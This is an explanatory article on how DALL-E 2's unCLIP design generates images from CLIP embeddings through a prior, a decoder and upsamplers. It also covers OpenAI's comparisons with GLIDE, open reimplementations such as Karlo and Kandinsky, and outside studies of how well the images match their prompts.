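# DALL-E 2 and unCLIP: generating images from CLIP embeddings

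## How DALL-E 2 turns a caption into an image

DALL-E 2 generated images from written descriptions. The American AI company OpenAI announced it in April 2022 as the successor to the first DALL-E (January 2021) and retired it in 2026. A user typed a caption, such as "a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square", and received pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. On its product page, *DALL·E 2*, OpenAI advertised "4x greater resolution" than the first DALL-E. The factor applies to each side, so the new images had sixteen times as many pixels.

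DALL-E 2 uses a design called unCLIP, which splits the work between two models. The first, the prior, takes the caption and generates a list of 1,024 numbers that summarises the picture to be made. This list is in the format used by CLIP, an earlier OpenAI system that converts pictures into such lists. The second model, the decoder, generates a small picture to fit the summary, and two further networks enlarge it. The design is called unCLIP because the decoder does the reverse of CLIP. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) set out the design in the month DALL-E 2 was announced.

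### What existed by early 2022

Most of DALL-E 2's parts already existed. Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced one of them, CLIP, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained two neural networks together on 400 million captioned images from the internet. One network turns an image into a vector, called an embedding, and the other does the same for text. At every training step, the researchers took a batch of N images with their N captions and computed the cosine similarity of all N × N pairings (the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way). N of those pairings are real and the other N² − N are mismatches. The loss measures how well the similarities identify the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption, so training pulls the embeddings of real pairs together and pushes those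 of mismatches apart. With a batch of 32,768, each step involved more than a billion pairings.

CLIP's training objective rewards embeddings only for helping to match images with captions, so they can leave out other details needed to reconstruct the image.

Diffusion models supply the ability to make pictures. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, took a training image x₀ and mixed it with random noise ε, in a proportion that depends on a step number t between 1 and 1,000:

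$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The coefficient ᾱ shrinks as t grows, so almost nothing of the image remains at step 1,000. A network learns to predict the noise from the noisy image and the step number, using a squared-error loss. Generation reverses the process, starting from pure noise and removing a little of the predicted noise at each step until the sample is clean. Giving the network a caption as an extra input makes the result depend on that caption.

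That extra input tends to have too weak an effect, and guidance is the standard remedy. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network to work both with and without the condition, simply by discarding the condition at random during training. At each step of generation one then computes both predictions and combines them. In the form that OpenAI's researchers use, with c for the caption, ∅ for an empty caption and s for the guidance scale:

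$$\hat{\varepsilon}(x_t|c) = \varepsilon(x_t|\varnothing) + s\,\big(\varepsilon(x_t|c) - \varepsilon(x_t|\varnothing)\big)$$

At s = 1, the two unconditional terms cancel and leave the ordinary conditional prediction, so a scale of 1 means no guidance. Above 1, each step goes past the conditional prediction, in the direction away from the unconditional one. (Ho and Salimans write the same formula with w = s − 1, so their w = 0 corresponds to OpenAI's s = 1.) This reduces variety. *Generative Models* (2026) describes the same tradeoff between diversity and how closely samples match the condition.

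OpenAI's first text-to-image system predicted images token by token instead of using diffusion. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) compressed each 256 × 256 image into a 32 × 32 grid of tokens, each with 8,192 possible values. They then trained a transformer with 12 billion parameters to take up to 256 text tokens and predict the 1,024 image tokens one by one, much as a language model continues a sentence. Another network turned the finished grid back into pixels. For most of the samples they showed, the researchers generated 512 candidates per caption and used CLIP to select the best. Predicting tokens in sequence is slow. *Image Generation Models* (2026) gives 30 seconds per image on a graphics processor as an example for this family of methods.

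*GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, December 2021) replaced the tokens with a diffusion model that works directly from the caption. Its main network has 3.5 billion parameters, about 2.3 billion for the image and 1.2 billion for a text encoder, and generates 64 × 64 pixel images. A second diffusion model with 1.5 billion parameters enlarges them to 256 × 256. The caption enters the main network both as a single summary vector and as a sequence of vectors, one per text token, which the network's attention layers can use at every step. unCLIP keeps all of these components and adds the CLIP embedding.

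### Why the problem splits in two

Let x be an image, y its caption and z the CLIP embedding of the image. A text-to-image system needs to sample from P(x|y), the distribution of images given a caption. Ramesh and colleagues factor it like this:

$$P(x|y) = P(x,z|y) = P(x|z,y)\,P(z|y)$$

The first equality holds because the embedding z is a deterministic function of the image x, so specifying both adds no information beyond x. The second is the chain rule of probability. The prior models P(z|y), and the decoder models P(x|z,y). If both networks had learned their distributions perfectly, sampling an embedding from the prior and then an image from the decoder would give an exact sample from P(x|y). In practice they only approximate those distributions, but splitting the task into two steps introduces no error by itself.

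The same factorization would hold for any deterministic summary of the image, such as its average colour, so it doesn't explain why DALL-E 2 uses CLIP embeddings. Aditya Ramesh, the lead author, gives three reasons in lecture slides that appear in NYU's *Text to Image models*. The decoder can use what CLIP has learned about the world and artistic styles, the space CLIP shares between images and text lets people edit images with language, and the trade-off between quality and variety improves. CLIP's training alone makes the first two plausible. The third has to be tested by experiment, and OpenAI's comparisons with GLIDE are relevant evidence.

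It may be unclear why DALL-E 2 needs a prior. CLIP already turns the caption into a vector in the same space as the image embeddings, and training pulls matching pairs together, so the decoder could seemingly use the text embedding directly.

One difficulty is that CLIP's image and text embeddings do not coincide. CLIP's loss requires a matching image and caption to be more similar than the mismatched pairs in their batch, but their embeddings can still be fairly far apart. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that models such as CLIP place images and texts "at arm's length" in the shared space. They attribute this gap to the encoders, which even before training confine their outputs to narrow cones of directions, and to contrastive training, which keeps the two cones apart. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026)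 also describes images and texts as occupying distinct regions. If a decoder trained on image embeddings were given a text embedding, the input would therefore be unlike anything in its training.

A fixed correction might close much of that gap, but it could not choose the details that the caption leaves open. Our teddy bear could be in daylight or under neon, in a photograph or a painting, near the camera or far away. Many image embeddings fit the same text embedding, so the system has to pick one. Ramesh and colleagues tried the shortcut, and the pictures were reasonable but worse than those made with a prior.

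### The prior

The prior has two versions, and both receive the caption and its CLIP text embedding. The embedding is a function of the caption, so in principle it adds no information, but it saves the network from computing something similar. Both versions drop the text input 10% of the time during training to make guidance possible.

The autoregressive prior uses a transformer to predict the embedding as a sequence of discrete symbols, so the researchers first had to convert 1,024 continuous numbers into a short sequence of symbols. They used principal component analysis, which re-expresses a set of vectors along the directions in which they vary most, and found that 319 of the 1,024 components preserve nearly all the information, with an average squared error below 1% when reconstructing the embedding. They connect this to sharpness-aware minimisation, a method they used to train their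 CLIP model, which sharply reduced the number of directions in use. They sorted the 319 components from most to least important, divided the range of each into 1,024 buckets, and trained the transformer to predict the bucket numbers in that order. Coarse features of the picture, such as the types of object in it, therefore come early in the sequence, and finer details of shape come later.

Each code in the string picks one of 1,024 buckets, which takes 10 bits, so the 319 codes that describe an image take 3,190 bits, or about 400 bytes. The first DALL-E's token grid took 13,312 bits for a smaller image.

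This version also takes a token that encodes the dot product between the image embedding and the text embedding. A higher dot product means that the caption describes the image better. The token holds the true value during training. During generation, the researchers draw the value from the top half of the distribution to steer the model toward an image embedding that fits the caption better than the median one does.

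The diffusion prior skips the buckets and denoises the continuous vector. It is also a transformer, and its input is a sequence made up of the encoded caption, the CLIP text embedding, the step number, the noisy image embedding and a final slot, from which the network's prediction is read off. With z⁽ᵗ⁾ for the image embedding after t steps of added noise, the loss is

$$L_{\text{prior}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert f_\theta(z^{(t)}, t, y) - z \rVert^2\,\right]$$

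Here the network f predicts the clean embedding z, whereas an ordinary diffusion model predicts the noise. Ramesh and colleagues found that this worked better for embeddings, although Ho and colleagues had found early in their work that predicting the clean image led to worse samples.

If a network predicted the embedding in one step under squared error, its best output would be the average of all embeddings that fit the caption. The average of the embeddings of a daylight photograph and a neon-lit painting may not correspond to any sensible picture. Diffusion has a loss that looks like plain regression, but it avoids this problem by starting from random numbers and producing one embedding over many steps, so different starting points lead to different embeddings.

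To improve the match with the caption, the system draws two image embeddings from the diffusion prior and keeps the one with the higher dot product with the text embedding. The first DALL-E similarly selected from 512 candidates, but DALL-E 2's selection takes less computation because it happens before any image is generated. In OpenAI's tests, the diffusion prior performed better than the autoregressive one and needed less computation to train.

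### The decoder

The decoder is GLIDE's 3.5-billion-parameter network, modified to use the CLIP embedding in two ways. It adds a learned projection of the embedding to the vector that encodes the step number, which is fed throughout the network. It also projects the embedding into four extra tokens and adds them to the sequence from GLIDE's text encoder, so the attention layers can use them along with the words of the caption.

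The caption reaches the decoder both through the prior and directly. Ramesh and colleagues kept the direct route hoping it would capture aspects of language that CLIP misses, such as which property belongs to which object, but it helped little.

During training, the researchers blanked out the embedding 10% of the time and the caption 50% of the time, which makes guidance possible. If the two drops are independent, the decoder had the caption alone in 0.10 × 0.50 = 5% of cases, which matches the figure the paper gives elsewhere. It had neither input in another 5%, the embedding alone in 45% and both in the remaining 45%. The decoder can therefore run from the caption alone, without any prior, but it was rarely trained to do so, whereas GLIDE, which has the same architecture, was trained only that way.

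### The upsamplers

The decoder produces an image 64 pixels on a side. Two more diffusion models enlarge it, the first from 64 to 256 pixels and the second from 256 to 1,024. Each starts from noise at the higher resolution and removes it, conditioned on the smaller image.

When DALL-E 2 generates an image, the small picture given to each upsampler comes from another network and has flaws that a shrunken photograph would not. To prepare the upsamplers for these flaws, the researchers slightly damaged the small pictures used in training, with a blur for the first upsampler and a more varied mix of degradations for the second. They also saved computation by training on random crops a quarter of the target size. The upsamplers can still run on full-size pictures without any change because they contain only convolutions, which apply the same local filter everywhere.

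Neither upsampler receives the caption, because the researchers found no benefit from including it, and neither uses guidance. The 64 × 64 pixel image must therefore already contain, at least in outline, whatever the caption calls for. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that this low base resolution is why their system renders complex scenes with little detail.

### One caption from start to finish

In the teddy bear example, CLIP's text encoder first converts the caption into a text embedding. The diffusion prior (1 billion parameters) then turns 1,024 random numbers into an image embedding in 64 denoising steps. DALL-E 2 runs the prior twice and keeps the image embedding that better matches the text embedding. The decoder (3.5 billion parameters) uses it to turn 64 × 64 noise into a small picture of a bear on a skateboard in 250 steps. The first upsampler (700 million parameters) enlarges the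 picture to 256 × 256 in 27 steps, and the second (300 million) enlarges it to 1024 × 1024 in 15.

Generating an image takes 420 denoising steps, counting both runs of the prior, and each step that uses guidance requires two predictions. Each network was trained with 1,000 noise levels, but faster sampling methods skip most of them. Excluding CLIP, the four models have about 5.5 billion parameters in total, less than half of the first DALL-E's 12 billion.

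The later stages have to generate much of the image's detail, because the embedding is far smaller than the image. A colour image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels consists of 3,145,728 values, three per pixel, which is 3,072 times the 1,024 values in the embedding. The decoder accounts for a factor of 12, since it produces a small image of 12,288 values, and each of the two upsamplers accounts for a factor of 16. Raw counts exaggerate the difference, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other and most of the 3 million values are predictable from the rest, but the embedding still cannot fully specify the image.

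The details that the embedding leaves out come from the networks' weights, which store general knowledge of how pictures look, and from the random starting noise. Ramesh and colleagues can separate the embedding from the noise for an existing image. They compute its embedding with CLIP, then run the decoder's deterministic sampling procedure in reverse to find the noise from which it would rebuild that image. The embedding holds the information that CLIP captures, and the noise holds the rest. If they keep the embedding but change the noise, the decoder produces a different picture that shares the features CLIP captured.

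### Training data and the production model

OpenAI first trained a new, larger CLIP model, then froze it before training the rest of the system. This CLIP model trained on about 650 million images with captions, 400 million from the original CLIP's dataset and roughly 250 million from the first DALL-E's. The researchers sampled from the two collections with equal probability, so an image from the smaller one came up about 1.6 times as often as one from the larger. They trained the prior, the decoder and the upsamplers on the DALL-E collection alone. The CLIP collection is noisier, which apparently does less harm when training CLIP than when training models that generate images, and including it made the generated images worse in early trials.

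These sizes and step counts describe the models in the paper. The public used a separate production version. According to Ramesh and colleagues, its models were of similar size, but OpenAI modified the architecture, trained for longer, and made product and safety changes, including the ability to repaint part of an image and measures against reproducing training pictures. OpenAI also used a larger dataset, filtered for aesthetic quality and safety. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes it as hundreds of millions of captioned images. Neither document gives the production model's exact specifications.

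The production version and the research models are easy to confuse because the paper uses both. The images on its opening pages, including the teddy bear, are selected samples from the production version, while the later experiments used the research models.

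## OpenAI's own comparisons and experiments

DALL-E 2's gain in quality looks large or modest depending on which earlier system it is compared with. OpenAI reported that evaluators preferred it to the first DALL-E 88.8% of the time for photorealism and 71.7% of the time for matching the caption. But the first DALL-E was fifteen months old by then, and GLIDE had appeared in between. GLIDE is also the more informative comparison, because unCLIP differs from it mainly in adding the CLIP embedding and the prior.

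### Human ratings against GLIDE

Ramesh and colleagues asked people to compare the two systems in three ways. For photorealism, raters saw a pair of images and chose the one that looked more real. For caption similarity, they also saw the caption and chose the image that fit it better. For diversity, they saw two grids of sixteen images each, one from each system for the same caption, and chose the more varied grid. The grid captions came from MS-COCO, a standard collection of photographs with captions written by people. In all three comparisons, raters could answer "Not sure".

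The table gives the percentage of comparisons that unCLIP won, with 95% confidence intervals based on samples of 1,000.

| Prior used in unCLIP | Photorealism | Caption similarity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 47.1 ± 3.1 | 41.1 ± 3.0 | 62.6 ± 3.0 |
| Diffusion | 48.9 ± 3.1 | 45.3 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.8 |

Only the photorealism intervals include 50%, which would be a tie. With the diffusion prior, the interval runs from 45.8% to 52.0%, so the data are compatible with no difference, although the researchers write that people slightly prefer GLIDE. GLIDE won on caption similarity, where the interval's upper end is 48.3%. unCLIP's lead in diversity is much larger.

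Before collecting these ratings, the researchers trained a model on 15,000 earlier human comparisons to predict photorealism ratings, then tuned each system's sampling settings to score well on it. They kept those settings for all three tests. One objection is that tuning for photorealism may have reduced the variety of GLIDE's images, since guidance trades variety for realism.

### Why guidance costs unCLIP less variety

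Ramesh and colleagues had people compare unCLIP with GLIDE at several guidance scales. With guidance turned down to 2.0, GLIDE came very close to unCLIP in photorealism and caption similarity, but its images were still less diverse.

The researchers illustrated the reason with a prompt for red roses in a green vase on a table. For unCLIP, they drew several image embeddings from the prior, kept them fixed, and raised only the decoder's guidance scale. The lighting and shadows became more realistic, but the content of each picture stayed the same. In GLIDE's pictures, the camera angle, colours and sizes became more alike as the guidance scale rose.

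GLIDE is conditioned only on the caption, which is the same for every image from a prompt, so strong guidance pushes all the images in the same direction. unCLIP's decoder also receives an image embedding, and the prior samples a different one for each image. Strong guidance makes each image more typical of its own embedding, so the images still differ as their embeddings do.

This protection applies only to guidance in the decoder. The researchers tested guidance on artistic images, using 512 captions written by the language model GPT-3 and scoring the results with a model trained on people's ratings of photographs. Guiding the prior made the results worse, so they guided only the decoder. Guidance then raised the aesthetic score of both systems without lowering unCLIP's recall, a measure of how much of the variety in real images a system covers.

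### FID on MS-COCO

Researchers also compare image generators with an automatic measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). One passes a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception, an image-recognition network, and records the network's internal features for each image. With μ for the mean of the features, Σ for their covariance matrix, and the subscripts r and g for real and generated images:

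$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID is better. The first term grows when the average features of the two sets differ, and the second grows when their features vary in different ways. A system that makes realistic but repetitive images therefore gets a poor score. The formula doesn't include the captions, so FID doesn't measure whether an image matches its caption.

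On MS-COCO, unCLIP had an FID of 10.39 with the diffusion prior and 10.63 with the autoregressive one, against 12.24 for GLIDE and about 28 for the first DALL-E. The 10.39 was a record among systems that had not trained on MS-COCO images. Some that had trained on them did better, such as Make-A-Scene with 7.55. The unCLIP results used a decoder guidance scale of only 1.25. Stronger guidance raised GLIDE's FID far more than unCLIP's, which agrees with the human ratings of diversity.

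Google's Imagen soon beat that record, with an FID of 7.27 as listed in *Kandinsky* (Razzhigaev, Shakhmatov and colleagues, 2023). *Kandinsky* also lists 17.89 for the first DALL-E, while OpenAI's researchers report about 28, so small differences between FID figures from separate papers deserve little weight.

### Whether the system needs a prior

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the prior, because GLIDE has neither a prior nor a CLIP image embedding. To test the prior more directly, Ramesh and colleagues trained two smaller models. One was a full unCLIP system with a diffusion prior. The other was a decoder trained from the start to generate images from CLIP text embeddings, so it needed no prior. They also tested skipping the prior in unCLIP by giving text embeddings directly to its decoder.

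On a test set, the full system had an FID of 7.99 (lower is better), compared with 9.16 for a decoder trained on text embeddings and 16.55 for the shortcut of giving text embeddings to a decoder trained on image embeddings. The shortcut's poor result is consistent with the gap between CLIP's text and image embeddings. The decoder trained on text embeddings avoids this mismatch, and its score was much closer to the full system's.

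People preferred the full system to the text-embedding decoder 57.0% of the time for photorealism and 53.1% of the time for caption similarity, both ± 3.1 points. This is fairly good evidence that the prior made pictures more realistic, but only borderline evidence that it made them fit their captions better, because the interval for caption similarity extends down to 50.0%, which would mean no preference.

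### What the embedding keeps and loses

Encoding an existing picture with CLIP and then decoding the embedding shows which features the embedding preserves. Ramesh and colleagues start from the embedding and the recovered noise that together rebuild the original, then add fresh randomness during the decoder's steps, in an amount set by a parameter η. At η = 0 the decoder reproduces the picture, and as η increases, the details that the embedding leaves out start to change. Variations of a surrealist painting kept its style and the clock in it, and variations of a logo kept its overlapping strokes and colour gradients. Features such as shape and orientation changed.

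The researchers can also blend two pictures by moving from one embedding to the other. They use spherical interpolation, which rotates between the vectors. For vectors of length 1, with ω for the angle between them and θ going from 0 to 1:

$$\text{slerp}(z_1, z_2, \theta) = \frac{\sin((1-\theta)\omega)}{\sin\omega}\, z_1 + \frac{\sin(\theta\omega)}{\sin\omega}\, z_2$$

Rotating one embedding toward the other suits CLIP because cosine similarity depends only on the direction of a vector. The intermediate embeddings produce pictures that mix the content and style of both originals. Interpolating the recovered noise as well makes the sequence begin and end with the exact originals. Using one random noise sample throughout allows any number of different sequences, but their endpoints generally don't match the originals.

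Editing a picture with words uses the same rotation. Suppose someone wants to turn a winter landscape into an autumn one. Let z_i be the CLIP embedding of the picture, z_t the text embedding of the new description and z_t0 that of a description of the picture as it is. The edit follows the direction from the old description to the new one:

$$z_d = \frac{z_t - z_{t_0}}{\lVert z_t - z_{t_0} \rVert}, \qquad z_\theta = \text{slerp}(z_i, z_d, \theta)$$

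The researchers increased θ from 0 to a maximum that was usually between 0.25 and 0.50, and kept the picture's recovered noise fixed. In their examples, a lion becomes a cub and a Victorian house becomes a modern one. The subtraction should cancel any offset that all text embeddings share, but it is apparently not essential, since the edits also worked well with "a photo" as the old description, or with no old description. The researchers showed examples of these edits but gave no success rate.

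To see how coarse and fine information separate within the CLIP embedding, OpenAI reconstructed images from only its leading principal components, increasing the number from 20 to 320. In one scene, the first components produced some kind of food and perhaps a container, which became tomatoes and a bottle as more components were added.

Another experiment used a known weakness of CLIP, which tends to classify a photograph of an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod. Given three options, OpenAI's CLIP model assigned "iPod" a probability of 99.98% and "Granny Smith" 0.02%. But when the decoder made variations of that photograph, it usually produced apples and never an iPod. CLIP's classification depends only on the image's similarity to each of the three options, and converting those similarities to probabilities can turn a small lead into near certainty. The decoder receives the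 whole image embedding, which evidently still contains information about the apple. A wrong label from CLIP is therefore poor evidence that the embedding has lost the object, though the embedding does lose other information, such as which of two objects has which colour.

### Open versions of the design

OpenAI did not release unCLIP's code or weights, so others had to build their own versions. The South Korean company Kakao Brain released one called Karlo in December 2022, as Choi reported in *Kakao Brain Unveils AI Artist 'Karlo 1.0' Model*. Karlo has a 1-billion-parameter prior and a 900-million-parameter decoder. Kakao Brain trained it on 115 million captioned images, less than half as many as OpenAI used for unCLIP's generative models. Kakao Brain's *Karlo-v1.0.alpha on COYO-100M and CC15M* gives an FID of 14.43 on MS-COCO, which is worse than unCLIP's 10.39. However, Kakao Brain used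 a decoder guidance scale of 8 where OpenAI used 1.25, and that difference would by itself tend to raise the FID.

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-unclip Model Card* describes Stable unCLIP, a version of the company's open text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, fine-tuned to accept a CLIP image embedding along with the prompt. It can make variations of a picture, or generate a new one from text if the user adds a prior.

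*un²CLIP* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used Stable unCLIP to improve CLIP itself. The researchers froze the image generator and fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder so that the generator could reconstruct pictures more accurately from the embeddings. They then tested CLIP on 135 pairs of images that it tends to confuse. A pair counted as correct only if CLIP matched both images to the right captions. For one of OpenAI's CLIP models, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 32.6%. The embeddings stayed the same length, so CLIP's training, and not just the size of the vector, had kept some of this detail out. When the researchers also trained the generator, reconstruction improved slightly but accuracy fell to 27.4%. They attribute the drop to the encoder moving away from CLIP's original embedding space.

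Researchers at the Russian company Sber and elsewhere built Kandinsky, which combines a prior with a decoder that works on a compressed version of the image. Razzhigaev and colleagues used it to compare several kinds of prior. They report CLIP scores, which measure the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of an image and its caption. Higher scores are better.

| Prior in Kandinsky | FID | CLIP score |
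|---|---|---|
| None (text embedding used directly) | 25.92 | 0.256 |
| Linear | 8.03 | 0.261 |
| Residual network | 8.61 | 0.249 |
| Diffusion | 9.86 | 0.287 |

The linear prior, a single layer that applies the same correction to every text embedding, achieved the best FID. It worked well even when trained on only 500 pictures of cats. But it always turns a given caption into the same embedding, and FID may not reveal this repetition because it pools images from thousands of captions. The diffusion prior had the best CLIP score and the best human ratings. Researchers still use the two-stage design. For example, *Creative Image Generation with Diffusion Models* (2026) builds on Kandinsky 2.1, which allows flexible control of the CLIP image embedding.

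Patel, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *ECLIPSE*, asked whether a prior needs a billion parameters. They trained priors of 33 or 34 million parameters that predict the image embedding in one pass, without diffusion. The loss combines squared error with a contrastive term that pulls the prediction towards its own caption's text embedding and away from those of other captions. With the decoder of Kandinsky 2.2, their prior scored 0.612 for colours on T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of whether images follow detailed prompts, against 0.577 for the original prior. Their prior was trained on 5 million captioned images, compared with 177 million for the original. However, the original's images scored higher on PickScore, a model that predicts which images people will prefer. Also by PickScore, existing diffusion priors did no better with many denoising steps than with two. The researchers did not use human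 raters to check either result.

In *Training-Free Diffusion Priors for Text-to-Image Generation via Optimization-based Visual Inversion*, Dell'Erba and Bagdanov (2025) gave text embeddings directly to the Kandinsky 2.2 decoder. The resulting images scored 0.457 on an extended version of T2I-CompBench, compared with 0.410 for the ECLIPSE prior, but looked less realistic. They conclude that such benchmarks give too much weight to similarity to the prompt and too little to realism. Their result is consistent with OpenAI's test, in which the prior's benefit was clearer for photorealism than for caption similarity.

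### Generating features before pixels

Most later image generators also use an intermediate representation, but it usually comes from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks trained to compress an image and reconstruct its pixels accurately. Because GLIDE generates pixels directly, the comparison with it does not show whether CLIP's features are a better intermediate target than VAE representations.

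In *BLIP3-o*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a language model that interprets the prompt, followed by a network that generates either CLIP or VAE features. They trained the versions on about 25 million images. CLIP features gave the best results on the prompt-following benchmarks GenEval and DPG-Bench, while VAE features gave the best FID. The best CLIP version used flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion. When the researchers instead trained the model to predict CLIP features with squared error, repeated runs of the same prompt produced almost identical images. unCLIP's diffusion prior avoids this problem, but the ECLIPSE prior, which relies partly on squared error, may not. Neither T2I-CompBench nor PickScore would detect this lack of variety.

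Tong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, using features from SigLIP-2, a newer image encoder of CLIP's type. They changed only the representation and its decoder. In their main example, the model trained on SigLIP-2 features improved 4.0 times as fast on GenEval and 4.6 times as fast on DPG-Bench as one trained on a leading VAE's features. The advantage held for image generators from 0.5 to 9.8 billion parameters. The VAE, however, reconstructed images more faithfully, especially images of text.

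These results support generating meaning-rich features first, but they don't specifically support using an embedding as small as unCLIP's. Chen and colleagues use 64 vectors per image. Tong and colleagues use 256 vectors of 1,152 numbers each. The total of 294,912 numbers is 288 times the size of unCLIP's embedding and almost twice the number of values in the 224 × 224 pixel image the vectors represent.

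*Both Semantics and Reconstruction Matter* (2025) identifies two problems with larger representations. The generator can produce features unlike those of any real image, which distorts objects, and the encoders discard fine detail that the generator then cannot learn. To address these problems, the researchers train a more compact representation for both meaning and accurate reconstruction. *SeFi-Image* (2026) instead uses separate representations for meaning and texture. During generation, the meaning representation is always less noisy, so it can guide the texture.

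## Outside tests of whether the images match the prompt

OpenAI's raters thought unCLIP's images fit their captions slightly less well than GLIDE's. Ramesh and colleagues also report that unCLIP has a weakness in attribute binding, or assigning each property in a prompt to the right object. They gave both systems the prompt "a red cube on top of a blue cube", and unCLIP had more trouble than GLIDE putting the right colour on each cube. They show sample images but give no counts.

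OpenAI's researchers hypothesised that the CLIP embedding doesn't record which property belongs to which object. They had the decoder rebuild existing pictures from their embeddings. In two of the three published examples, the rebuilt pictures mixed up the colours of two objects, and in the third the relative sizes were unreliable. The prior can't have caused these errors, because the embeddings came from existing pictures. Either the embedding lacks the information or the decoder fails to use it.

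CLIP's training makes it plausible that the information is missing. To match a picture of the two cubes with its caption, CLIP only has to distinguish that caption from the others in the batch, and a batch will hardly ever also contain "a blue cube on top of a red cube". It is usually enough to detect cubes and the colors red and blue. Results on Winoground, a benchmark that tests whether models can match images to captions with the same words in a different order, also suggest that the information is missing. Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) point out in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* that none of the models tested on Winoground, including CLIP, did significantly better than chance.

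The decoder also receives the caption, which specifies which cube is red. The caption may have helped so little because the decoder learned to rely on the embedding, which was missing from far fewer training examples than the caption was.

unCLIP also garbled written text, such as the lettering on the signs it produced for the prompt "A sign that says deep learning". Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the embedding may not record spelling precisely, and that the caption's encoding probably makes the problem worse. The encoding splits text into tokens, often whole words or chunks of words, and the model receives a code for each token instead of its letters. To write a token correctly, the model must therefore have been trained on images that show it written out. They didn't test either explanation. Garbled lettering is no longer typical of leading systems, and OpenAI advertised accurate text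 when it launched GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025.

### Three studies of DALL-E 2

Outside researchers tested the production version of DALL-E 2, not the research models in the paper. Marcus, Davis and Aaronson gave it fourteen prompts and looked at ten images for each. At least one image was fully correct for five of the prompts, but all ten were correct for none of them.

DALL-E 2 did best on a prompt for a couple in evening wear caught in a downpour without umbrellas. Six of the ten photographic images were right, as were five of the ten oil paintings; the other five paintings included an umbrella. It gave a maple tree bare branches in a New England January, which the researchers had expected to be hard. But none of the images for "An old man is talking to his parents" showed an old man with two even older people. If a prompt named only two or three objects, they almost always appeared.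 Their properties usually appeared too, though not necessarily on the right objects, which fits what OpenAI had found with the cubes.

Marcus and colleagues note that the right standard depends on the use. An illustrator who picks the best of ten images can tolerate nine bad ones, but a safety-critical application can't. Their figures are weak evidence of how the model performs in ordinary use, since they wrote the prompts to test suspected weaknesses and graded the images themselves.

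In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) used simpler prompts and independent judges. They chose fifteen relations, eight physical (such as "in", "on" and "under") and seven involving an agent (such as "pushing" and "helping"). For each relation they made five prompts by drawing pairs at random from six objects and six agents, with a few restrictions to keep the prompts sensible. They collected 18 images for each of the 75 prompts, or 1,350 in all. Each of 169 participants saw ten of the prompts, one at a time, and selected every image that matched the prompt.

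On average, participants accepted 22.2% of the images, with a 95% confidence interval from 18.3% to 26.6%. They accepted 28.4% of the images for prompts with agents and 16.9% for physical prompts. The researchers suspect that generous judgments explain some of this difference, since participants could take a picture of two robots touching as one robot helping another.

"Touching" scored highest, averaging 42%, but participants accepted 87% of the images for "a child touching a bowl" and only 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". DALL-E 2 was also much better at drawing a spoon in a cup than a cup on a spoon. Conwell and Ullman conclude that its successes probably come more from familiar combinations in the training images than from any understanding of the relation. This is the natural explanation, but they couldn't check it because OpenAI hadn't published the training data. The random pairings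 also produced odd prompts, such as a box on a knife, so the 22.2% would probably have been higher for prompts that people typically write.

In *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) tested how DALL-E 2 handles words that could play two roles in a picture. When a prompt included "bat", the model often drew both the animal and the baseball bat, whereas a reader would settle on one meaning. A word could also affect an object it didn't describe, so that "a fish and a gold ingot" produced a golden fish. The researchers generated twelve images per prompt and, for this second effect, compared them with images from slightly altered prompts, such as "a fish and an ingot".

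| Effect | Example | Images showing it | Control images showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word drawn in two senses | "A bat is flying over a baseball stadium" | about 80% | no control |
| One word modifies two objects | "A fish and a gold ingot" | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| One word names an object and modifies another | "A zebra and a street" (which gave zebra crossings) | 92.5% | 6.6% |

The paper's text gives the first figure as 80.3% of 216 images, but its table adds up to 164 of 204, or 80.4%. The total of 204 matches seventeen prompts with twelve images each.

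Rassin and colleagues built these prompts to bring out the effect, so the high percentages don't measure how often users would see it. But the controls are good evidence that the extra word caused the leaks. More explicit prompts usually prevented them. For example, "a fruit bat" produced only the animal.

Given a description of a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird near a construction site, DALL-E 2 drew both kinds of crane, and the birds took on some features of the machines. The word "crane" seems to cause the error, although it wasn't in the prompt. The error didn't occur when the prompt said just "a bird". The researchers infer that DALL-E 2 first maps the prompt to concepts and only then draws them. That would fit a design that passes through a CLIP embedding, but they leave open whether the fault lies in encoding the text or in generating the image.

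### Where the errors come from

Outsiders couldn't settle that question, because they saw only the prompts and the finished pictures. They couldn't give the decoder an embedding from a real picture or inspect what the prior had produced for "a monkey touching an iguana".

Conwell and Ullman indirectly tested whether CLIP is sensitive to relations. They used a public version of CLIP to score how well each image matched its prompt, then compared the average score for each prompt with the participants' judgments. The correlation was 0.39, which they take as a sign that CLIP is at least partly sensitive to relations. This is weak evidence, because an image that leaves out the iguana should get a low score from both CLIP and people, even if CLIP is not sensitive to "touching".

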